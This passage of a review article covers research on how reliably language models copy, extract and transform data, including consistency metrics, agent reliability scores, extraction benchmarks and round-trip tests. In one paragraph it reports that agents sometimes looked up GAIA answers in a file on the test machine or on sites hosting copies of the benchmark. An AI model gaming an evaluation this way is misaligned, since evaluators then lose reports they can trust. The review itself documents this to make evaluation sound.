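| Claude Sonnet 4.5, short | 51.4% | 47% | 4.4 |
| Qwen-Turbo, detailed | 34.4% | 32% | 2.4 |

Zhou and colleagues say that the gap between the run-level rate and the all-runs rate peaks for models of middling accuracy, as we would expect mathematically. A problem with success probability p adds p to the run-level rate and p⁵ to the all-runs rate. The difference is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is about 0.67. A model that fails or solves nearly every problem has few with intermediate values of p, so its gap is small.

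But the pattern is loose. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both solve about half of the problems, yet Gemini's gap is four times as large as Claude's. Of Claude's 257 correct programs, 235 were for the 47 problems it solved every time. Of Gemini's 269, only 180 were for problems it always solved, and the other 89 were for problems it sometimes failed. At the top of the range, o4-mini has nearly as large a gap as Gemini 2.5 Flash. No model scored above 86.2%, so the experiment can't show how quickly the gap closes as accuracy approaches 100%.

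The paper also reports that the two measures can rank models differently. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.1-mini on run-level success, 59.6% to 58.4%, but had a lower all-runs rate, 47.5% to 50%. This is weak evidence, because the difference in the all-runs rate is about three problems. With the short prompt, GPT-4.1 had the higher all-runs rate.

Neither the prompt nor the type of model made a clear difference to stability. But the two prompts were similar, and with only 100 problems the researchers would usually have missed a four-point effect. The four reasoning models had about the same gaps as other models of equal accuracy, but four models are too few to establish whether reasoning affects stability.

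About 58% of the rejected programs gave a wrong answer, 27% ran out of time and 11% crashed. Someone who used these programs without LeetCode's tests would notice most of the crashes and timeouts, but the wrong answers would appear without any error.

Programming problems are only a stand-in for data transformation. In both, the input and the instruction determine what is correct, and a model can also convert a ledger by writing code. But LeetCode problems are hard because they require a clever algorithm, whereas the code that converts a ledger is usually simple and the difficulty comes from messy data. A model that copies values directly doesn't need to find an algorithm. Zhou and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on another kind of task, such as turning questions into database queries.

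### A data analysis with real records

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested a task closer to everyday data work. The data were 12 yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, with inconsistent names, missing values and mistakes. The task was to combine the files, find people reappointed to the same position, calculate each department's yearly reappointment rate, fit a regression line and draw a chart. Six models wrote code for this at four temperatures, both as one script and as five separate scripts, with ten runs for each combination. That gives 48 combinations and 480 runs, but only 42 of the combinations are distinct because GPT-5-mini ignores temperature.

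The researchers checked whether the code ran, whether the output had the right columns and types, whether it matched a human analyst's output, and whether the ten runs matched each other. Nearly all of the output that the runs produced had the right structure. Agreement with the analyst was much lower, and it was lowest for the steps that transform the data most, finding reappointments and calculating the rates. Where a model's reappointment rate differed from the analyst's, it was nearly always too low. Runs with identical settings also produced different results, even at temperature zero.

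The regression results fell into clusters, probably because each cluster came from a different choice earlier in the analysis. For example, code that looks for reappointments has to sort the records by date. If two records have the same date, the sorting method determines which counts as the first appointment. Some scripts also dropped records with no organisation name, while others kept them. Each choice is a single line of code, but it changed which records reached the regression. The slope was positive in some runs and negative in others. Most runs matched the analyst's finding of no statistically significant relationship, but a few would have led a reader to conclude that there was one.

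Not all of these differences are errors. Cui and Alexander wrote the instructions the way a manager might brief a junior analyst and left some details open, so more than one output was defensible. People also disagree when they analyse the same data. In an experiment the paper cites, 29 teams used one dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine didn't. But a user who runs the analysis once sees one clean table and can't tell that another run would have handled the ties differently.

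Splitting the task into five scripts made failures easier to see but no less common. Gemini Flash 3 finished every run when it wrote a single script and none when it wrote five, because the second script always looked for its input file in the wrong place. The models in this experiment couldn't run their code and correct it. An agent that could do both would probably have fixed the file path, but it would have had less reason to notice the sorting problem, because that produces no error message.

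### Measuring the reliability of agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Rabanser and colleagues propose outcome consistency, mentioned earlier, as one of twelve metrics for agents. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether the runs on a task all succeed or all fail |
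| | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether they use them in the same order |
| | Resources | How little the cost and time vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when field names, field order or date formats change, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
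| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How close confidence is to the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Predictability matters most for silent failures, because an agent that could tell when it was probably wrong could warn the user. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then grouped the tasks by confidence and found the difference between average confidence and success rate in each group. Calibration is 1 minus the average of these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose an agent gives 90% confidence on each of 100 invoices and gets 70 right. The difference is 0.2, so its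 calibration is 0.8. If it instead gives 70% confidence every time, its calibration is 1, the highest possible score, but the ratings don't show the user which 30 invoices are wrong. A second measure, discrimination, tests whether the ratings separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure.

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. The other was τ-bench, from which they used 26 of the 50 airline requests because an earlier study had found mistakes in the remaining 24. Each agent did each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

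Their main conclusion is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents usually coped with failed tools and changed data formats. This is encouraging for data work, although the researchers tried only a limited range of changes. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA hasn't, and it has worsened in some recent models. On τ-bench, the researchers set aside the tasks with the lowest confidence, but most models did no better on the rest than if tasks had been removed at random. With most of these models, a company that checked only its agent's least confident outputs would catch few more errors than if it checked outputs at random.

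The Princeton team posts its latest results on its website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026, the newest models it covered were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and it had no results for models released after them. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

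How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends a good deal on how one combines the metrics. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, with safety reported separately. In the tracker's main table, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But robustness is a third of that score, and even the worst agent gets 0.84 on it, which limits how much the total can vary. Outcome consistency is only a ninth of the overall score. On that metric, the four most accurate agents have the four highest scores, from 0.81 to 0.87. An agent that is right half the time has the lowest, 0.55, and the least accurate agent gets 0.80 because it fails so regularly. So the most accurate of these models do seem to be more consistent in their results, and the overall score partly hides this.

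The metrics are also less independent of accuracy than the researchers intend. If an agent always gives 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objected that the equal weights are arbitrary, since a bank and a research assistant need different things. The reviewer added that confidence ratings can change with the wording of the question, that the safety scores depend on another language model's judgement, and that if some metrics tend to rise and fall together, the overall score counts the same property twice. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want other weights. For data transformation, it would make sense to drop the two metrics on actions, because an accountant doesn't care whether the agent opened the ledger or the exchange-rate table first.

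The researchers also reject the objection that models will become reliable on their own as they improve. They agree that a model that is always right is also consistent, but they argue that two models with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in whether a user can tell in advance which tasks will fail.

An early version of the paper also contained an error in the formula for outcome consistency. It gave a task 0 unless all five runs had the same result, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. The corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04. While making corrections, the team also found that agents could sometimes look up GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They blocked these routes and also ran the newest models, and the general trend stayed the same.

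### Errors that repeat

An agent that fails a task in the same way on every run gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) looked for such cases in software repair. Four models each made five attempts, at a temperature of 0.5, to fix each of 50 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Mehta recorded how often each model submitted a fix and how often the fix passed the project's tests. Mehta also counted the bugs for which a model submitted a fix on all five runs and every fix failed.

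| Model | Runs with a fix submitted | Runs with a fix that passed | Bugs with five failed fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Gemini fixed more bugs than GPT-5, but GPT-5 would have ranked highest and Gemini lowest if they had been judged only on whether they finished their work. Gemini's failures were easier to notice because it often submitted nothing. On one bug, it repeated the same search commands in all five runs until it reached the 250-step limit.

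In some cases the five failed fixes clearly came from one misunderstanding. Astropy, a library for astronomers, was silently converting a certain kind of data when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was to delete the four lines that did this, but on all five runs Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that this behavior would change in future. GPT-5 made the same mistake on all five of its runs, so a user who compared the ten fixes would have found that they agreed.

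It is less certain how common this is. Mehta describes the repeated fixes as nearly identical and reports that GPT-5's failed fixes for the same bug averaged 0.85 on a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.53 for fixes to different bugs. But any two attempts at one bug will tend to change the same file and use the same names, so they would look alike even if the ideas behind them differed. The overlap in their actual text was only 0.27. A project's tests may also sometimes reject a valid fix, which would likewise show up as five failures out of five.

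Asking the models to think first didn't help. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% when it had to explain the bug before editing any code, and to 44.0% when it had to write a failing test first. In another experiment, Mehta applied the correct fix in advance and gave the models the original bug report, so the right response was to change nothing. All four models still edited the code on at least 60% of runs. The equivalent in data work would be a model that alters a table that is already clean.

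Repeating the same request can't expose an error that comes out the same every time, but asking about the same data in a different way might. James Bach, a software tester, tried this on four models that are now old, using a text that contained recipes for apple pie, pumpkin pie, onion soup and beef Wellington. His program first asked a model ten times to list the ingredients of the apple pie. It then asked the model repeatedly whether each item that had appeared on any of the lists was in the apple pie recipe.

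The miss rate is how often an item that appeared on at least one list was absent from the others. The repudiation rate is how often the model denied an item that it had listed. Most models included ingredients from the other recipes unless the prompt had two extra sentences telling them to ignore those recipes. GPT-4.1 left those ingredients out without the extra sentences and never contradicted its own lists. A Llama model answered no to every question about an ingredient, even when it had listed that ingredient correctly.

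The second question exposed real errors by Google's Gemma. With the shorter prompt, Gemma listed ingredients from other recipes, then often answered "no" when asked directly whether they belonged. But it also rejected granulated sugar, which is in the recipe. With the longer prompt, it rejected only egg, and did so every time, although it had always listed and confirmed egg with the shorter prompt. The recipe does include an egg, to brush on the crust. A contradiction therefore shows that one of the two answers is wrong, but the user has to read the recipe to find out which.

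The method can't detect an item that the model omits on every run, because the second round only covers items from the first. If a model leaves the delivery charge off an invoice on all ten runs, the second round won't include it, and both the miss rate and the repudiation rate for that invoice can be zero.

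## Experiments that check every value against a known answer

Comparing each value with a reference answer can reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, which repeated runs can't do. Researchers have made this comparison for copied numbers, records extracted from documents, lists with planted errors and questions about spreadsheets.

### Copying a list of numbers

The simplest of these tasks is copying constants into code. In January 2026, Haque and colleagues tested it on 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They gave each model lists of 100, 300 or 500 numbers, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, and asked for Python code that put every number in its own variable. They used two prompts, one for the variables alone and one for code that also added them up. They ran each combination of model, length and prompt 100 times, for a total of 6,600 runs. A program searched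 each output for the exact digits of every number on the list and counted the run as perfect if it found them all.

About 41% of the runs with 100 numbers were perfect. None of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers were.

| Model | Perfect runs, 100 numbers | Average share copied, 100 numbers | 300 numbers | 500 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 73.9% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 99.9% | 52.9% | 25.9% |
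| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.5% | 99.7% | 11.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 99.7% | 23.2% | 1.5% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 0% | 36.4% | 13.4% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 236B | 0% | 44.8% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

Larger models weren't reliably better. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which has 236 billion parameters (values learned in training), never copied all 100 numbers, while Llama 3.2, which has 3 billion, did so in most runs.

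Models failed on long lists in two ways. Some outputs contained many of the numbers but not all. Others looked like code but contained none of the numbers, a failure the paper calls derailment. Derailment happened in 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 56.5% of those with 500. The same model could fail in either way. On a list of 300, the median run of gpt-oss-20b contained 214 numbers, but a quarter of its runs contained none.

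A constant error rate per number can't explain such a steep drop. gpt-oss-120b copied 100 numbers perfectly about 200 times in a row, so by the rule of three, its failure rate at that length is below about 1.5%. If every number in a longer list had the same risk of error, the q^N formula predicts that at least 95% of its 300-number lists would be perfect.

A limit on output length probably explains part of the drop. The best run of gpt-oss-120b contained 269 numbers when the list had 300, and 271 when it had 500. For gpt-oss-20b, the best runs contained 265 and 259. A cap on tokens would keep the maximum about the same for both list lengths, which would be unlikely if the models were only losing their place in the list. Haque and colleagues also suspect a cap, but they didn't analyse the raw outputs and say they can't prove it. Some of the derailment might also come from server settings that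 cut off long prompts, because a model can't copy numbers it never received.

The test included none of the leading closed models, and some of the 11 it did include, such as CodeLlama, date from 2023 or 2024, so it gives little idea of how often a current model would fail. The scoring program also ignored order and extra numbers, so code that put every number in the wrong variable, or added an invented one, would count as perfect. If the model rounded a number or wrote it in scientific notation, the program counted it as missing.

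### Copying repetitive text

Later in 2026, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* found that frontier models, the most capable ones available, still make copying mistakes, especially when the text repeats itself. The researchers had models copy strings made of only two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 tokens long, and convert Python lists of 200 to 500 items. Every model became less accurate as the input grew. In another test, the researchers repeated a short string many times and flipped some of the symbols at random. Accuracy fell as the number of repeated passages rose.

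*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* attributes this to how models represent the position of each token. Their design favours a shortcut in which the model finds the place in the source that matches the last few tokens it wrote, then writes whatever comes next there. The shortcut works if every passage in the source is different. But if a ledger has the row "delivery, 15.00" on both the third line and the ninth, a model that relies on the shortcut could copy the third line and then carry on from the tenth, leaving out the lines in between.

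The results in *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) fit this explanation. Frontier models copied random strings accurately but failed on repetitive ones. When copying a string of 300 identical characters with its reasoning turned off, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes too few and sometimes nothing. Across all lengths, it returned 112 empty outputs: 69 for strings of identical characters, 43 for moderately repetitive strings and none for random ones.

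If this is right, random decimals are an easier test than many business records, which repeat the same names, dates and amounts. A user who tests a model on random data could overestimate how reliably it handles those records.

*When Copying Is Hard* (2026) found errors inside copied passages and near their ends, and offers a remedy called CopyGen. When the model begins to copy, CopyGen proposes a stretch of the source as the continuation, and the model checks it token by token. This made copying more accurate and faster. Haque and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, keeping the numbers in a file and having the model write code that loads it, so that the model doesn't have to copy them.

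### Scoring an extracted record

A program can score a copy just by checking whether two texts are identical. Extraction is harder to score because a model can write a correct value in several ways. Benchmarks usually start by giving each value a path, its location in the record. For example, guarantors.0.name is the path to the first guarantor's name, because numbering starts at zero. The program then compares the values at the same path in the output and the reference answer.

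Benchmarks differ in what they count as a match. Singh and colleagues' Structured Output Benchmark requires an exact match. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gives each field its own rule. An identifier has to match exactly, an amount can be off by 0.1%, and a language model judges whether two names mean the same thing. An unrelated benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), converts dates to a standard format and tidies up spaces, then requires every value to match exactly.

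Lists also need a rule for pairing rows. Singh and colleagues pair them by position, as in the earlier invoice example. Zhang and colleagues pair them in whatever way leaves the fewest mismatched values, and Ferguson and colleagues ask a language model to pair them.

An invented lease record illustrates how much the rules matter. The lease has no break date (the date on which the tenant can end the lease early).

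| Path | Reference answer | Output | Exact match, rows by position | Rule for each field, rows in any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tenant | ABC Corporation | ABC Corp | wrong | right |
| start_date | 2026-04-01 | 2026-04-01 | right | right |
| floor_area | 1250 | 1249.6 | wrong | right |
| break_date | null | 2029-06-30 | wrong | wrong |
| guarantors.0.name | Lee | Novak | wrong | right |
| guarantors.0.limit | 10000 | 20000 | wrong | right |
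| guarantors.1.name | Novak | Lee | wrong | right |
| guarantors.1.limit | 20000 | 10000 | wrong | right |
| **Score** | | | **1 of 8 (12.5%)** | **7 of 8 (87.5%)** |

The same output scores 12.5% under the strict rule and 87.5% under the looser one. Its one serious mistake, the invented break date, counts as a single wrong value under either rule. The strict rule counts shortening "Corporation" as an equally large error.

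Looser rules can let wrong values pass. A tolerance of 0.1% allows an error of up to 1,000 in an amount of one million, and a language model might accept "ABC Corp" when the lease is with a different company in the same group.

Zhang and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of values in the output that are right, and recall is the share of values in the reference answer that the output got right. Dropped rows lower recall, and invented rows lower precision. The earlier invoice without its gloves row scored 18% when rows were matched by position. Under this method, all eight values in the output are right, out of eleven in the reference answer, so precision is 100%, recall is 73% and F1 is 84%.

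Ferguson and colleagues also separate omissions, where a field is missing, from fabrications, where the model gives a value for a field that is null in the reference answer, such as the break date. When the model's value differs from the reference value, someone has to look at the document to find out whether the model misread the right value, picked up a neighbouring one or made one up.

### Valid records with wrong values

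The benchmark by Singh and colleagues has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 based on PDFs and 115 based on meetings. The researchers converted everything to text before testing the 21 models, so the results reflect how well the models extracted values rather than how well they could process images or audio.

| Source | Best value accuracy | Most records entirely right, any model |
|---|---|---|
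| Wikipedia passages | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Text from PDFs | 67.2% | 13.0% |
| Meeting transcripts | 23.7% | 0.9% |

Schema validity was much higher. On the Wikipedia records, the median model produced valid output 97.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 reached 99.97%, yet it got only 48.6% of those records entirely right. On the meeting transcripts, most models still produced valid output at least 80% of the time.

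Some of the errors are only differences in wording, and the researchers acknowledge that exact matching penalises "USA" where the reference answer has "United States". Their sample record, which asks whether two film directors have the same nationality, has six values: two names, two nationalities, a true-or-false answer and a written explanation. A model that gets all six right but words the explanation differently from the reference scores 83%, and the record doesn't count as entirely right.

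A more lenient measure in the benchmark gives partial credit for shared words. On the meeting transcripts, it raises the score of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 23.7% to 46.4%. But it also gives credit for mistakes. In one meeting, the team chose a target market of "15 to 35 years", and a model that wrote "25 to 35" scored 57% for that value. The true share of acceptable values on the transcripts is therefore hard to determine, but it is clearly far below the share of valid records.

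The test conditions may also have held the models back, because the researchers turned reasoning off wherever they could and capped outputs at 2,048 tokens. Output that broke the schema scored zero on value accuracy, so that score also reflects whether models followed the schema. All 21 models are now at least a generation old. The researchers also have a commercial interest, since their company, JigsawStack, makes one of the models, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall.

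Constrained decoding made little difference to value accuracy when Singh and colleagues tried it with three models on the meeting transcripts. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell by 0.7 points for GPT-5.4.

In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) show in more detail what happens to the errors. They work at a university in Berlin and have no product in the test. They used GPT-4o to create records such as sick-leave requests and support tickets, and then to write an email from each one. After checking and cleaning the results by hand, they had 995 emails with known answers. GPT-4o and 22 open models then had to turn the emails back into records.

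In one version of the test, the prompt contained the schema and an example. In another, the prompt was the same but the software also enforced the schema. These are the totals across models:

| | Schema in the prompt | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Records entirely right | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Outputs that failed completely | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
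| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Enforcing the schema removed nearly all of the complete failures but didn't produce any more correct records. Wrong values and extra fields increased by about 6,500, the same effect described earlier for the price of the lamps. Many of the complete failures came from Phi-3, a family of small models, but stronger models didn't benefit either. GPT-4o made at least one mistake in 473 of the 995 emails without enforcement and in 555 with it.

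The study also shows how a good average can hide many faulty records. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, the two best models, had an F1 score of 0.96 with the schema in the prompt, but got only about 52% of the emails entirely right. An email has six or seven values on average, so if errors were independent, 52% would correspond to about 90% accuracy per value. The F1 score is higher than that partly because it includes field names and gives partial credit for near matches. As with Singh and colleagues' benchmark, some of the "wrong" values are probably harmless rewordings.

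### Long outputs and dropped records

In February 2026, Ferguson and colleagues at Contextual AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses, published a benchmark of 35 PDFs of five kinds, with 12,867 values in the reference answers. They ran six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic once on each document, and 107 of the 210 outputs were valid. They didn't test a product of their own.

The schema for company financial reports has 369 fields, and human annotators needed about eight hours per report to fill them in. In 42 attempts, the models never produced a valid output. But most of these failures were easy to notice. Nineteen outputs were empty, and another 20 had a comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON doesn't allow but a few lines of code could remove. Since the benchmark gives no credit for values in an invalid output, its scores don't show how many of the values in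 those 20 outputs were right.

The sports results showed the opposite pattern, with 27 of 30 outputs (90%) valid but only 12.5% of the fields passing. A field in this schema can be an entire list of athletes, and Ferguson and colleagues explain that a list could fail because of its structure even when most of its values were right, so the 12.5% doesn't mean that seven out of eight values were wrong. The whole guarantor list in the lease record above would fail in the same way if the model had put the limits in the wrong place.

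Long outputs were a bigger problem than long documents. The loan agreements averaged 137 pages, but the schema had only 13 fields, and the four models that could open the agreements got between 81% and 87% right. (The two Claude models scored zero because Anthropic's service didn't accept PDFs over 100 pages.) The research papers averaged 42 pages, but listing all their citations took about 25,000 tokens, and scores ranged from 0% to 49%.

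The number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77 when the researchers turned on constrained decoding, which should have prevented the stray commas. The drop was largely because all three companies' services rejected the résumé schema as too complex. The models still produced no valid output for the financial reports.

Zhang and colleagues published the other ExtractBench in July 2026. They work for LlamaIndex, which sells an extraction service called LlamaExtract, and its top version came first in their results. The benchmark has 370 documents, including scanned forms and long synthetic lists, and compares 14 systems. Some are models that read the document and write the whole record in one go. Others are coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, which can write a program to read the document, check the result and revise it. The remainder are commercial extraction services. The table shows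 F1 scores for six of them:

| System | Up to 10 pages | Over 50 pages | Tables of over 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one call | 87.9% | 27.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, one call | 77.4% | 35.8% | 7.2% |

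On long documents, systems failed mainly by dropping entire records rather than misreading them. All six models that worked in a single call scored below 10% on the largest tables. Someone who spot-checks such an output could find every checked row correct even though most of the table is missing.

The exact ranking warrants caution because the company has an interest in the result and some of the reference answers came from agreement among extraction systems. The drop on long documents is more believable, because a competitor's service and both coding agents also did far better than the single-call models. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the ability to write and run code, because the coding agents used leading models while the single-call systems were small or cheap ones. A fair test would run the same model both as a coding agent and in a single call.

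Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite error as typical of dense forms, where the model fills in a field that is blank on the page. Claude Code scored 93.6% on long lists and 82.4% on dense documents.

### Finding errors in a table

*Can LLMs Serve as a Data Error Detection Engine?* (Plazotta and Klettke, 2026), a workshop paper from the University of Regensburg, tested ten models on finding errors in data, the first step of data cleaning. The models did not have to correct the errors. Some of the data sets were lists of colours, car brands or capital cities, to which the researchers had added unrelated words such as "tree" and "dinner". Others were customer tables with contradictions between columns, such as a German phone number for someone who lives in another country, or an age that doesn't fit the date of birth.

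The models found nearly all the stray words in lists of 100 entries, 93% in lists of 1,000 and 75% in lists of 10,000. The averages for the longest lists may be too high, because many runs at that length timed out or hit an error and have no score. On the customer tables, the average fell from 90% for 100 customers to 81% for 2,000.

Some of these tasks are very easy for ordinary software. In one, models had to find 1,000 stray words in a list of 10,000 entries, where the remaining entries were each one of five colours. A one-line program that flags anything other than those colours would find them all. Claude Opus 4.5 found 99.5%, GPT-5 mini 57% and gpt-oss-20b 4%.

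A program can recalculate an age in the customer tables, but it needs a database of streets to notice that a street isn't in the stated city. A model may know this from its training, yet errors of this kind made up 70–90% of those the models missed in these tables.

The paper's "accuracy" is the share of planted errors that a model found, which is recall, so a model that flagged every entry would score 100%. Plazotta and Klettke mention that models sometimes reported words that weren't in the list, but these false alarms don't lower the score. In automatic table cleaning, false alarms matter as much as misses, because each one could lead to a change in a correct value.

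### Omissions in spreadsheets

In most of these tests, the researchers told the model which fields to fill. An office worker's question about a spreadsheet is usually vaguer, and part of the work is finding where the answer is. For *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) collected 70 such questions from professionals in 13 fields, each with a complete workbook or data file. All three work at Surge AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. They tested 20 model configurations in September 2026, giving each one five attempts per task and an hour per attempt. The models could write and run Python code.

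Each task has a list of criteria, about 11 on average, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. An AI agent that can open the file grades each attempt. In 39 of the tasks, the answer has to include every item of a set and nothing else. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate at 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3%. The median was 19.3%.

These figures don't show how often the models would fail on an average spreadsheet, because the professionals wrote the tasks around work that AI models had already got wrong, and a single missed criterion fails an attempt. With only 70 tasks, the standard error for the top score could be as high as 5.8 points. Newer models do better, though, with Gemini 4 Argon scoring 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

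Garre and colleagues examined four failed answers closely, and each left out something in the file. In one task, the user wanted the location and number of a cabinet, which appeared only in a diagram pasted onto a worksheet. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the number of a different cabinet, which it had found in a table. In another task, GPT-6 Astra had to list the codes that mark patients as housebound in a medical data set. It gave only three of the eight codes, though with the right values.

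GPT-6 Astra also had to recommend products that were ready for production. It recommended two and wrote that the workbook didn't identify who was handling a pending certification. Another tab contained that information and showed that only one of the products was cleared. This kind of omission is particularly risky because a user who reads that the information is missing has less reason to look for it.

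In the remaining example, the user wanted a table of tenancies where a discount was about to end or where the tenant could use a break clause, which allows a tenant to leave early. Nine qualified. Muse Spark 1.3 listed the six with discounts about to end but left out the three that qualified only because of a break clause. The break clauses were on a separate tab, where a filter hid one of the three.

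The answer listed six correct tenancies but missed three others, so its precision was 100% and its recall was 67%. A user who checked each row of the answer against the workbook would find that every tenancy qualified. To find the missing three, the user would have to open the tab with the break clauses, clear the filter and go through the list again.

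## Experiments that make a change and then reverse it

Reference answers can take hours to prepare. A round-trip experiment avoids this work by having a model change a document and then undo the change. The researcher compares the result with the original document, which serves as the reference answer.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

Suppose a charity's ledger has five entries:

| Date | Item | Category | Amount |
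|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | hall hire | rent | 800.00 |
| 5 March | rail tickets | travel | 64.00 |
| 5 March | printer paper | supplies | 23.50 |
| 9 March | taxi | travel | 18.00 |
| 12 March | envelopes | supplies | 7.20 |

In one session, the model splits the ledger into one file per expense category. In a second session, with no memory of the first, it receives the three files and merges them into one ledger. A perfect model would return the original. Sorting by date isn't enough to restore the order because two entries are dated 5 March, so the first instruction must also require a record of each entry's position.

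Suppose the merged ledger has no taxi fare and gives the price of the rail tickets as 46.00. If each entry is worth a fifth of the score, this ledger scores 60%. The researcher can calculate this score without knowing what the three files should have contained, but it doesn't show whether the model made the mistakes while splitting or merging.

Laban and colleagues built a benchmark called DELEGATE-52 from chains of such round trips. Each one starts from the document that the last one produced, errors included. An interaction is a single edit, so a round trip takes two. The reconstruction score, RS@k, compares the original with the version after k interactions:

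RS@k = sim(original, version after k/2 round trips)

Here sim is a similarity function that gives 100% if the two versions have the same content and 0% if none of the original content remains. RS@20 is the score after ten round trips.

### Measuring similarity

Two versions of a document can differ in ways that don't matter, and what matters depends on the field. The order of moves matters in a chess game, for example, but the order of events in a calendar file doesn't. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a parser and a similarity function for each of the 52 fields of work in DELEGATE-52. The parser turns the text into elements such as ledger entries, ingredients or moves, and the function compares them. To test the scoring, they removed K of the N blocks in a document and required the score to be no higher than 1 − K/N. A ledger missing one of its five entries could score at most 80%.

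The researchers also tested whether more general measures could have replaced the parser-based scores, using 9,851 reconstructed documents. These measures included the number of changed characters, the longest sequence of words that the two versions share, and embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The researchers also asked GPT 5.4 to rate how similar the versions were. They calculated each measure's rank correlation with the parser-based scores, which is 1 if both put the documents in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

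GPT 5.4 did best, with a correlation of 0.63. But many documents were easy to score because they had obviously lost or gained a lot of text. Among those within 20% of the original length, GPT 5.4's correlation was 0.47, and the other measures ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. The character and word measures penalised harmless reformatting, while the model's ratings and the embeddings gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

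This comparison treats the parser-based scores as correct, although the researchers accept that their parsers probably miss some details. They also refined the parsers on outputs from two OpenAI models, GPT 5.2 and GPT 5 Mini, so the parsers may be worse at handling formatting that only other companies' models use.

Ordinary prose may contain little to parse. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, uses a panel of models to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a sentence keeps its meaning after a round trip. In its example, a speaker denies accusing someone of lying but clearly hints at it. If the denial comes back without the hint, the translation gets a 3.

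### Results of DELEGATE-52

The benchmark has 310 work environments, about six for each field. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, such as a ledger, a recipe, a musical score or a description of a crystal. Each environment also has five to ten reversible edits and some distractors, which are related files that the model doesn't need. The instructions never mention that someone will reverse the edit. The model works through the edits in random order, one per session, and starts again if it runs out before the tenth round trip.

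The main experiment, from April 2026, had 19 models write out the edited documents themselves, so every edit was a direct transformation. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 80.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.1% and GPT 5.4 at 71.5%. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT 5.4, scored 14.7%. Given that rate of improvement, models released since GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026 probably do better.

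Python code was the exception. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a May 2026 clarification by the same Microsoft researchers, puts the average loss for Python at under 1%. One possible reason is that developers can train models on code by running it and checking the result automatically, which is harder to do with a recipe.

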